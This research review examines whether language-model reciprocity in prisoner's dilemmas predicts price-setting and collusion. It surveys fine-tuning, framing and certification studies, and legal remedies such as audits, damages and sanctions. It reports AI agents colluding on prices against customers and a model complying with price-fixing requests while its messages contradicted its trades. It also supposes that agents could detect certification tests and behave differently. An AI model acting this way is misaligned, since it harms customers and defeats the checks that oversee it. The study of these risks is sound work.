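Researchers can run thousands of copies of one language model in a dilemma and thousands more in a market, which they can't do with a person. So they can test directly whether a model that reciprocates in a dilemma will also retaliate when a rival cuts its price. So far they have tested parts of this question. In some studies they change the story but keep the payoffs fixed, in one they train models on dilemmas and then have them set prices, and in others they examine whether an agent's past affects how it treats a new rival or responds to a request to collude.

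### The same payoffs told as business or friendship

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 four one-shot games, all built from payoffs of 10, 5, 3 and 2. One was the prisoner's dilemma, and in the mildest, cooperating was the better move whatever the other player did. Each game came with one of five stories, including a meeting between two chief executives and a chat between two friends seeking a compromise. The researchers ran each combination of game and story 300 times per model.

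In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the business and friendship stories. They ran no models themselves and read the cooperation rates off the published charts.

| Model | Dilemma, business | Dilemma, friends | All four games, business | All four games, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% | 14% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 45% | 99% |
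| LLaMa-2 | 3% | 91% | 40% | 96% |

Their main result is that the friendship story raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points (0.307). This figure is deliberately cautious because they shrank every difference by 30 percent to test whether the conclusion would hold. Before shrinking, the average difference is about 44 points, and in the prisoner's dilemma alone it is 70.

The stories changed the goal as well as the setting, though. In the business story the points stood for a firm's profit, while GPT-4 said its goal in cooperating with a friend was to benefit the friendship. A model with a different goal will choose differently even if the points stay the same.

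A model also can't retaliate in a one-shot game, and its choices there predict its pricing poorly. GPT-4 never cooperated in the business version of the dilemma, but GPT-4 agents priced well above the competitive level in Fish and colleagues' repeated market.

Newer models seem less sensitive to how the game is described. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had copies of four models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a standard, a moralised or a risk-focused description, none of which described a market. The largest difference between descriptions was 19 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and between 3 and 9 points for the other three models.

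Rewriting the model's assigned persona had a much larger effect. In games between two copies of GPT-5.2, the model cooperated 98 percent of the time when the prompt described a strategic persona plainly and 23 percent when it described the same persona in more detail, a difference of 75 percentage points. Against four fixed programs, the average difference was 27 points.

Reciprocity could explain why the effect grew. With $r$ for reciprocity and $q$ for forgiveness, the long-run formula for two copies of a reactive player gives the share of cooperative moves as

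$$s=\frac{q}{1-r}.$$

Suppose a new story raises a player's chance of cooperating from 0.95 to 0.99 after the other cooperates, and from 0.05 to 0.09 after the other defects. Reciprocity, the difference between the two chances, stays at 0.90, but cooperation rises from 50 to 90 percent because each player responds to the other's greater willingness to cooperate. A large framing effect between two copies therefore doesn't show that their reciprocity changed. This explanation would also fit the Zurich experiment, where the game's name affected how much people contributed but not how they said they would respond to others. Cooperation rates alone can't confirm it for GPT-5.2, and in DeepSeek the effect was slightly smaller between copies than against the programs.

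### Training on dilemmas, then setting prices

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further on examples of the behaviour they wanted, and then put it in Calvano and colleagues' market. The examples were sequential prisoner's dilemmas, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each of two new versions got 400 examples, with varied payoffs, worked reasoning and the best choice for one kind of player:

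- The rational player maximises its own expected payoff.
- The moral player gives half its weight to its own expected payoff and half to what it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy.

Lu and colleagues then tested each version and the original GPT-4o in six sequential dilemmas, 50 times each. For the pricing test, they paired each model with a copy of itself for 300 periods and ran this three times with each of Fish and colleagues' two prompts. P1 includes a warning against undermining profit, and P2 includes a statement that undercutting sells more. The table gives second movers' cooperation rates and the average price over the last 20 periods, with the price index in brackets.

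| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Reciprocity | Price with P1 | Price with P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 1.84 (0.81) | 1.53 (0.12) |
| Moral version | 89% | 6% | 0.83 | 1.64 (0.37) | 1.44 (−0.08) |
| Rational version | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.73 (0.56) | 1.48 (0.00) |

The most reciprocal model charged the highest prices, but the rational version, which never reciprocated cooperation in the dilemma, charged more than the moral version, which nearly always did. Three models with three runs each are too few to establish a ranking. But with P1, a model with zero reciprocity ended up more than halfway to the monopoly price, so a low reciprocity score doesn't guarantee low prices.

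The rational version scored zero because a sequential dilemma ends after the second move, so a self-interested second mover has no reason to repay anything. The score measures a preference for reciprocity, which the rational version's training did not give it. In a market that lasts 300 periods, a self-interested agent can benefit from keeping prices high, and Lu and colleagues report that the rational agents avoided aggressive price cuts under P1. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini also hardly ever cooperated in these dilemmas, without any fine-tuning. A capable strategic model could therefore get the lowest possible score on a one-shot test.

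The moral version's overall score does not show how much its behavior differed between games. In five of the six dilemmas, it always cooperated after cooperation and never after defection, for a reciprocity of 1. In the sixth, with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it cooperated 32 percent of the time after cooperation and 38 percent after defection. In that game, the players average 50 points each when one defects and the other cooperates, but 45 when both cooperate. A player who asks what would happen if everyone followed its rule therefore has a reason not to repay cooperation.

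Its low prices are harder to explain. A seller with the moral preference cares partly about the profit it would make if both firms charged its own price, and this profit is highest at the monopoly price. If two such sellers each choose the best price for the current period, the markup in this market is

$$p-1=\frac{\mu}{1-1.5\,q},$$

where $q$ is now each firm's sales. This gives a price of about 1.71, well above the competitive 1.47, without any retaliation. (The formula is the same as the one for the highest price that matching can defend at δ = 0.5.) The actual moral pairs charged 1.64 and 1.44. Lu and colleagues say that pricing below the competitive level fits a preference for rules that everyone could follow. But the preference they trained counts only the two players' payoffs and leaves out the customers, so it should have raised prices. The fine-tuning may have taught the model something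 looser about acting morally.

The moral version also changed its price very little after settling on one. When Lu and colleagues paired it with the rational version under P1, it charged 1.68 on average, while its rival charged about 3 cents less and earned more. So a model that almost always answered defection with defection in the dilemma did not match its rival's slightly lower price in the market. This is weak evidence against the inference that reciprocity carries over to pricing, because the 3-cent difference is small and Lu and colleagues report no forced price cuts.

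The prompt affected prices more than the fine-tuning did. Switching from P1 to P2 lowered each pair's price by 0.20 to 0.31, while prices differed between the three models by at most 0.20 with P1 and 0.09 with P2.

### Bringing a habit to a new rival

An agent's reciprocity could also come from its experience with a particular partner. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, studied whether agents that had colluded before would collude again with an unfamiliar rival. They treated the choice of pricing software as a game in which each firm picks a type of pretrained agent and a rule for how that agent should adapt, and then the two agents interact.

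Collusion often recovered among Q-learning agents with equal costs. In the equilibria that Luo and colleagues found, where neither firm would gain by picking a different type of agent, the firms captured about 50 to 70 percent of the monopolist's extra profit after 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. When one firm's unit cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1, the lower-cost firm had more to gain from undercutting, and collusion didn't last.

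Luo and colleagues put a record of earlier play into a language model's prompt instead of training the model. They used GPT-5-mini, allowed only four prices between about 1.25 and 1.92, and ran each market for 50 rounds. Agents with no record mostly charged the competitive price unless the market happened to start at high prices.

Two kinds of agent did best. One had a record of playing against tit-for-tat and a hint to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it. The other had no hint, but had a record of playing against a Q-learning agent that was good at sustaining collusion. Against copies of themselves and each other, they earned 0.29 to 0.31 per period, roughly 60 to 75 percent of the extra profit available.

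The record seems to have mattered more than the hint. The agent with the tit-for-tat record captured 37 percent of the extra profit against an opponent drawn at random from the six kinds in the comparison. An agent with the same hint but a record of playing against its own copy captured 15 percent.

Most of the language-model agents behaved like grim triggers, staying at competitive prices once cooperation had broken down. The agent with a record of playing tit-for-tat was more forgiving. It kept trying high prices even after a long period of competitive pricing, and gradually brought some opponents back to them. The other successful agent quickly returned to competitive pricing when its rival defected, and earned less against the same opponents.

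A language model that has colluded with one rival can go on to collude with another, at least while it can still read the record. This is a narrower transfer than from a dilemma to a market, because the record already contained prices and profits. Luo and colleagues also found no evidence of credible threats among their pretrained pairs, so the agents may not have had good reason to carry out their grim-trigger punishments.

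### Requests to join a scheme

A model might also help a cartel because someone asks it to. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) put Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, in the position of a Deutsche Bank silver trader, using chats from a real price-fixing lawsuit. In each simulation, another bank's trader asked it six times to help push the price of silver. Margolin tested five wordings of the requests and ran ten simulations of each.

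With neutral wording, the model traded in the requested direction 5 percent of the time. This rose to 25 percent when the request stressed a shared loss ("If it stays up here, we're both underwater") and to 33 percent when it also made the model responsible for preventing the loss. Stressing a gain had no clear effect. A second model, Ministral 3 14B, complied with 27 percent of the neutral requests, and none of the other wordings reliably changed that rate.

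These results concern obedience to a request and don't show how either model would respond to a price cut. But they do show that a story can affect a model's choice more through the earlier conversation it shaped than through its wording at the moment of choice, and any comparison between a dilemma and a market has to account for this. When Margolin returned to saved decisions and changed only the latest request, the average probability that Gemma would comply rose from 18 percent to between 25 and 30 percent. Changing only the earlier conversation raised it to about 41 percent.

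The model's messages also poorly predicted its actions. With the loss wording, it agreed in its messages to 20 of the 60 requests but traded on only 2 of them, and it traded on 13 others that it hadn't agreed to.

### A matched test

A decisive test would give the same models the same payoffs as an abstract dilemma and as a market. The two-price market can follow *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), in which each seller has one high and one low price, and the payoffs can be the logit duopoly's profits multiplied by 100. Four versions would separate the effect of the story from the effect of having more choices:

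| Version | Story | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract dilemma | Two players earning points | Two options |
| Two-price market | Two sellers earning profit | 1.47 or 1.92 |
| Abstract scale | Two players earning points | 15 numbered options |
| Full market | Two sellers earning profit | 15 prices |

Everything else has to stay the same, including the goal, the persona, the size of the numbers, the memory and the chance of another round. Every version should include the full payoff table, or none should. Otherwise, a difference between the dilemma and the market could come from the payoff information provided.

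Each trial would begin with the same ten-round history of mutual cooperation, translated into the terms of the version. The experimenter would then copy the game and force one player to defect or cut its price in one copy only, as Tran and Yu did. Comparing the two copies gives three scores and an outcome:

- Detection: whether the other player can say who changed their move and when, both when it sees the move and when it has to work it out from its own payoff.
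- Retaliation: how much more it defects, or how much further it lowers its price, than in the unchanged copy. In the two versions with 15 choices, the experimenter would subtract the best-response baseline of about 0.4.
- Forgiveness: how many rounds it takes to return to cooperation or to its earlier price.
- Outcome: whether the forced move raised the profit of the player who made it.

The test should include a model told to play tit-for-tat, as a check that it can detect retaliation. Models can follow such instructions, at least loosely. In a bidding game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, agents told to match low bids and punish exploitation lowered their bids until they were near the best joint outcome. One agent reasoned that keeping its bid low would gain it more in the long run than retaliating against a slightly higher bid, so even an instructed agent may tolerate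 small defections.

The versions with 15 choices are essential because retaliation can carry over to pricing and still fail to protect the price. At δ = 0.95, a player who defects once against tit-for-tat loses about 18 points in either two-choice version, but only about 6 by cutting its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one period in the full market. If the rival matches only part of the cut, the cut can be profitable.

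The possible results would mean different things:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Models with higher dilemma scores retaliate more in the full market, and cuts against them lose money | The inference holds |
| The ranking of models survives in the two-price market but not with 15 choices | The score captures whether a model retaliates but not how strongly |
| The ranking already disappears in the two-price market | The market story changes how models respond |
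| Cuts also lose money against models with low scores | A low score doesn't rule out enforcement |

Repeating the test with a very low chance of another round, such as 10 percent, would show whether the models retaliate for strategic reasons, since a strategic model should then stop retaliating.

The test also needs about 29 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between dilemma scores and retaliation in the market, or about 13 models if the correlation is 0.7. Most of the pricing studies have tested fewer than ten, and several versions of one model with different prompts don't count as independent cases.

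Searches of recent preprints found no study that has run this comparison. The results so far suggest that giving models more choices is more likely to change the ranking than changing the story is. Changing the story had only modest effects on the newer models that Ye and colleagues tested. But four of the five models that Pal and colleagues questioned never cooperated right after being exploited in a dilemma, while only one of the nine prompted models in Tran and Yu's market punished a 10 percent price cut. These last two studies used mostly different models, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

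## Keeping reciprocity while barring cartel retaliation

Suppose a retailer uses one AI agent to buy stock and another to set prices. The buying agent stops ordering from a supplier that broke a contract. The pricing agent starts a price war against a rival that undercut the retailer. Both agents noticed a defection, punished it and may later forgive it, so they could get the same reciprocity score.

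The boycott and the price war protect forms of cooperation that affect customers differently. When suppliers keep their contracts, they and the retailer gain, and customers usually do too. Rival sellers that keep their prices up gain at customers' expense, and in the logit duopoly customers lose more than the sellers gain. The incentive condition doesn't account for customers, so a rule that allows the boycott and bars the price war needs a different criterion.

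### Three possible rules

The simplest rule would ban retaliation only in pricing. That ban would also cover lawful price matching, and leave the agent open to exploitation, if any reaction to a rival's price counts as retaliation. For example, if a rival cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66, an agent that has to stay at 1.925 earns 0.20 per period, while one free to make its most profitable reply, about 1.55, earns 0.30.

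Sellers can also get around a ban that covers only pricing. They can divide a market by product or territory and punish a defector by entering its territory. A retailer's agent could also stop buying from a supplier because that supplier serves a discounter. This looks like a boycott over a broken contract, but it protects high retail prices.

A ban on retaliation that harms outsiders comes closer to the real difference. It has to specify which outsiders count, since a retailer with reliable suppliers may take business from its competitors, and nobody would want to forbid that. If only customers count, the ban is still hard to apply, because a cartel's customers pay less only during a price war. The threat of retaliation harms them by preventing price cuts. Nobody observes the cuts that were prevented, so an authority would have to estimate what prices would have been without the threat.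 Price matching could be allowed in a market with many sellers but banned in a duopoly, where patient firms that match each other can hold a price close to the monopoly level.

The last rule would bar pricing responses beyond the best-response baseline of about 0.4. An agent could then protect its current sales but couldn't punish. Exact price matching, a response of 1, would break this rule even where it saves customers money. Garra's data on DeepSeek agents show how easily the rule could misfire. A regression on the agents' prices implies that, with either of Fish and colleagues' prompts, they eventually followed about 95 percent of a lasting change in a rival's price. Yet with P2 the average price was below the competitive level. (The estimate is rough because the agents' prices rarely moved.)

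The baseline rule also allows some high prices even when neither firm punishes the other. In the logit duopoly, a rival that knows the agent will always make its best single-period reply can raise its price to about 1.64 and leave it there. The agent then charges about 1.55. The rival earns 6 percent more and the agent 32 percent more than they would at the competitive price.

| Rule | Supplier boycott | Price war | Exact price matching | Can rivals exploit the agent? |
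|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction to rivals' prices | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Yes, it can't follow a cut |
| No retaliation that harms customers | Allowed | Barred if an authority can show the harm | Depends on the market | Less easily, as it can still retaliate where customers don't pay |
| No pricing response beyond the baseline | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Partly, it can protect sales but not deter cuts |

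The baseline rule can't extend beyond pricing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the best single-round reply is always to defect, so a buying agent held to that standard could never reward a reliable supplier. Even within pricing, a response above the baseline works better as a reason to investigate than as proof of collusion. An investigator could check whether prices are above the competitive level and whether the response makes a price cut unprofitable.

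### Harrington's ban on algorithms that reward and punish

Harrington's proposal in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* resembles the baseline rule. He defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a high price and punish it for departing from that price. Courts can't see such a strategy in a manager's head, so US law targets the communication that helps firms adopt it. A pricing algorithm's strategy can, in principle, be observed, so Harrington would ban certain pricing algorithms outright, even if the firms using them never communicated.

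An authority could read the algorithm's code, or feed the algorithm market histories and record the prices it sets. Reading the code may work for a Q-learning agent's lookup table, but an investigator would learn little about a neural network that way. The authority would test for punishment by varying rivals' past prices while holding costs and demand fixed.

Harrington doesn't want to ban every algorithm that uses rivals' past prices, since a firm may need them to estimate its own demand. He argues that the useful features of pricing software, such as estimating demand and reacting quickly to market conditions, differ from the features that sustain collusion. To find out which features to prohibit, he proposes three steps:

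1. Run many learning algorithms in simulated markets and record which ones reach high prices.
2. Look for properties that the high-priced algorithms have and the competitive ones lack.
3. Run the simulations again with those properties forbidden, and check that high prices become rarer without distorting competitive ones.

He would judge a candidate ban by its likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{algorithm is prohibited}\mid\text{it is collusive})}{\Pr(\text{algorithm is prohibited}\mid\text{it is competitive})}$$

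Suppose a test flags 60 percent of collusive algorithms and 5 percent of competitive ones. If only one algorithm in fifty colludes, about 80 percent of those flagged will be competitive. Banning flagged algorithms without further inquiry would require a much more accurate test.

Later experiments suggest that such a property is harder to find than it seemed in 2018. Coupled learners reach high prices without punishment, while GPT-5.2 punished price cuts but seldom reached cartel-like prices. Harrington describes a non-collusive algorithm as one whose price doesn't depend on rivals responding in a particular way. Tran and Yu's deterred agents would count as collusive by that description, but they would pass a test that varies rivals' past prices, because they never retaliate.

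### Auditing missed profits

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose an audit that doesn't require the auditor to identify punishment. A seller passes if its prices were close to the best replies to the market conditions it faced, as measured by calibrated regret. They count the punishment equilibria of repeated games as collusive. A seller can pass whatever its rivals do, and the auditor needs only the seller's records, not its code.

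The audit penalises a cartel member for passing up profitable price cuts, which the threat of retaliation discourages, but not for the retaliation itself. If a grim-trigger firm returns permanently to the competitive price, its price is a best reply and its regret is zero. In the logit duopoly, even a tit-for-tat firm that matches a rival's cut to 1.66 passes if the rival has already returned to 1.925, because 1.66 is the most profitable reply to that price. The deterred agents fail, as does the seller that leads a best-responding rival to higher prices. That seller could raise its current profit by about 7 percent by cutting its price from 1.64 to 1.50.

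Price matching passes the audit when it leads to competitive prices and fails when it keeps prices high. This seems better than banning it or always allowing it. Rivals can't easily exploit an agent that passes, because it always responds in its own short-term interest. But in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline and colleagues show that under a weaker regret standard, which requires only that no single fixed price would have done better in hindsight, one seller could steer another into high prices and both would pass.

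The original audit required the algorithm to charge every available price with some probability, including prices a shop would never want to post. The 2025 version also drops this requirement and assumes the worst about the prices the seller didn't try. As described earlier, the main weakness is still that a seller can pass by acting as if its costs were higher than they are.

### Tacit collusion in US and EU law

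Current law mostly separates the cases by how firms came to cooperate, rather than by whom their cooperation harms. In the United States, tacit collusion doesn't violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act without further evidence of an agreement, and courts nearly always look for evidence of communication. In a 1988 opinion quoted by Harrington and by Hartline and colleagues, Judge Breyer explained that the problem is finding a remedy, since a court can hardly order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". The baseline rule and the regret audit are in effect attempts to write such an order for software.

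Harrington doubts that a court would find a meeting of minds between two programs, whose managers may not have expected them to collude. He suggests instead using Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and doesn't require an agreement.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union likewise covers agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2026) contrasts this standard with algorithmic tacit collusion, which arises without human involvement. Regulators can act earlier by blocking a merger that would make tacit collusion likely under the Airtours conditions.

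Recent legal changes have mostly concerned shared software and proof of collusion. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software let landlords share confidential data and align their rents. According to Keppo and colleagues, the settlement, published in 2026, targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information. San Francisco went further in 2024 and, according to Hartline and colleagues, banned algorithmic rent-setting outright. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that a 2025 California law, Assembly Bill 325, protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

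Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* describes Harrington's test for an unlawful agreement to adopt the same third-party pricing software. Under such an agreement, the prices the software sets should rise as more firms adopt it, and adopters should charge more on average than non-adopters. The test could provide evidence under the EU's Article 101, but it wouldn't cover two agents that separately learned to punish each other's price cuts.

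### A warning, damages and a new seller

Garra tested three measures in the logit duopoly with DeepSeek-V3.1, using seven runs of 300 periods for each measure and prompt:

- A warning in the prompt that someone is monitoring the market.
- Expected damages, which reduce a firm's profit by the chance of detection times its accumulated overcharge. The agents see only the reduced profit and don't know about the penalty.
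- An active entrant, a third seller that draws its price at random from around the old competitive price of 1.47.

| Measure | Price index, P1 | P1 runs above the competitive price | Price index, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | −0.09 |
| Active entrant | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | −0.57 |

The entrant row uses a lower competitive price of about 1.38, so it already allows for the ordinary effect of a third seller. The entrant may work partly because it ignores the other sellers' prices, so a price war can't deter it. But an authority can't easily add such a seller to a real market, and a real firm wouldn't price at random.

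Expected damages look more practical. By the end of the P1 runs, they took less than 5 percent of the agents' profit, yet prices were close to the competitive level. Garra based them on a model by Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but fixed fines don't. Calculating the damages requires the competitive and monopoly prices, which Garra took from the demand formula. An authority would have to estimate these prices and would face the same uncertainty about costs that weakens the regret audit.

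### Telling agents not to collude

A direct instruction can have a much larger effect, but the effect isn't dependable. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5-mini, the instruction that lowered prices to 1.04 left each firm with about a tenth of its competitive profit, so no firm would willingly keep it. When one of the two agents couldn't see the other's past prices, the same instruction led to prices of 1.44, just below the competitive level.

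The certification paper found nearly the opposite with a small, 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. An instruction to avoid collusion raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90 but lowered the agents' share of the monopolist's extra profit from 0.44 to 0.19. The paper attributes this to the model becoming less rational with the longer prompt, and reports that such instructions worked better on GPT-5.4.

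Prompt wording that seems harmless can also affect collusion. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two Gemini agents choose output for two products. Each agent took over one product after two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, but they had only partly specialised after five rounds when it was about beating the competitor. The demonstration was small, with ten rounds per prompt, but it suggests that banning aggressive language from prompts could make collusion easier.

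### Public sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written prohibition with one that a separate program enforced. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. The program checked public market data for signs that the firms were dividing the market. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms could earn credits towards lighter penalties by competing again.

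The program has the same parts as a trigger strategy, but it serves people outside the cartel. Collusion is no longer profitable when the probability of punishment times the expected loss equals or exceeds the extra profit from colluding.

The study ran each condition 90 times, across three models and three mixed pairs, and graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| Condition | Average grade | Severe cases |
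|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written prohibition | 3.0 | 44% |
| Public sanctions | 1.8 | 6% |

Sanctions lowered the average grade for every model and pair. The written prohibition lowered it for some but raised it for others, including GPT-5 Mini, whose grade rose from 2.9 to 3.6. A model of the same name had obeyed the instruction in Keppo and colleagues' market. Whether a model obeys therefore depends on the wording or the market, so an authority couldn't assume that a prompt tested in one market would work in another.

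The threat alone didn't stop the agents, as the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The grades also rely on market concentration and specialisation, which the program monitored, so agents could have learned to avoid fines by spreading their output without helping customers much. The firms' total profit fell by 16 percent, but fines may account for part of that.

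Sanctions can also fail. In the certification paper, a language model acting as a "warden" set the fines, usually at a few percent of profit, and the price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64. The size of the fines alone probably doesn't explain why they worked less well than Garra's damages, which were also small by the end. Garra's damages followed a fixed formula and grew with the overcharge, so agents could learn from their profits that lower prices paid better.

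### Hidden prices, new partners and certification

Hiding rivals' prices and reshuffling partners worked best together in Arslan and colleagues' runs. But it is hard to hide a price from competitors while showing it to every customer on a public website, and only a platform that controls who competes with whom can reshuffle sellers.

Certification would require an agent to pass behavioural tests before it sets prices. The certification paper recommends keeping the tests off the public internet, changing them often, and testing the agent against copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors. Varied opponents matter because Q-learning agents that collude with their usual partner can look competitive with a stranger. An agent would have to price sensibly near the competitive level, and a change to its prompt or training would void the certificate.

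An agent might also recognise the test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Both the certification paper and the 2024 audit paper draw this comparison. The 2024 paper therefore favours auditing the prices an algorithm charges once it is in use. The two approaches could complement each other, since certification can stop a bad agent before it reaches customers and an audit can catch one that was wrongly certified.

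The certification paper also tested a way to make an agent pass. It identified 100 moments at which an agent's behaviour had most changed expected profits, half towards collusion and half towards competition, used them to calculate a direction in the model's internal activity, and shifted that activity along it. This lowered the average price from 1.67 to 1.49, close to the competitive price of 1.47. Other language models that read the agents' reasoning detected no corresponding change, so a regulator would have to verify such an intervention through prices.

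### Does useful reciprocity survive?

None of these experiments tested whether a measure that lowered prices also changed how the agent treated a supplier, a colleague or a partner in a dilemma. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that separating harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation is still an open problem.

Measures that act on the market should be the safest for reciprocity. Damages, a new entrant, hidden prices and an audit of pricing records all leave a language model's weights unchanged, so a buying agent built on the same model should treat suppliers as before. Reshuffling is an exception if a platform also applies it to buyers and suppliers, because reciprocity depends on the same partners meeting again.

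Instructions and changes to the model itself are riskier. If one agent both buys stock and sets prices, telling it not to coordinate with other firms could make it less willing to keep a reliable supplier or drop an unreliable one. Pushing a model's internal activity towards competition could have the same effect, since the researchers chose the direction using only a pricing game. A firm could also respond to Harrington's ban by training its agent never to retaliate, which would make it easier for suppliers to cheat the agent.

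One encouraging result comes from an experiment that wasn't designed as a remedy for collusion. The version of GPT-4o that Lu and colleagues trained on moral choices kept most of its reciprocity in dilemmas but charged less than the original model when acting as a seller. The pricing test was small, so this shows at most that lower prices don't always require giving up reciprocity.

A proper test would run the same agent, with and without the measure, in two repeated games: one where a supplier sometimes fails to deliver, and one where a rival cuts its price. The measure would succeed if the supplier still lost money by cheating the agent on a delivery, but the rival could now profit by undercutting the agent's price.
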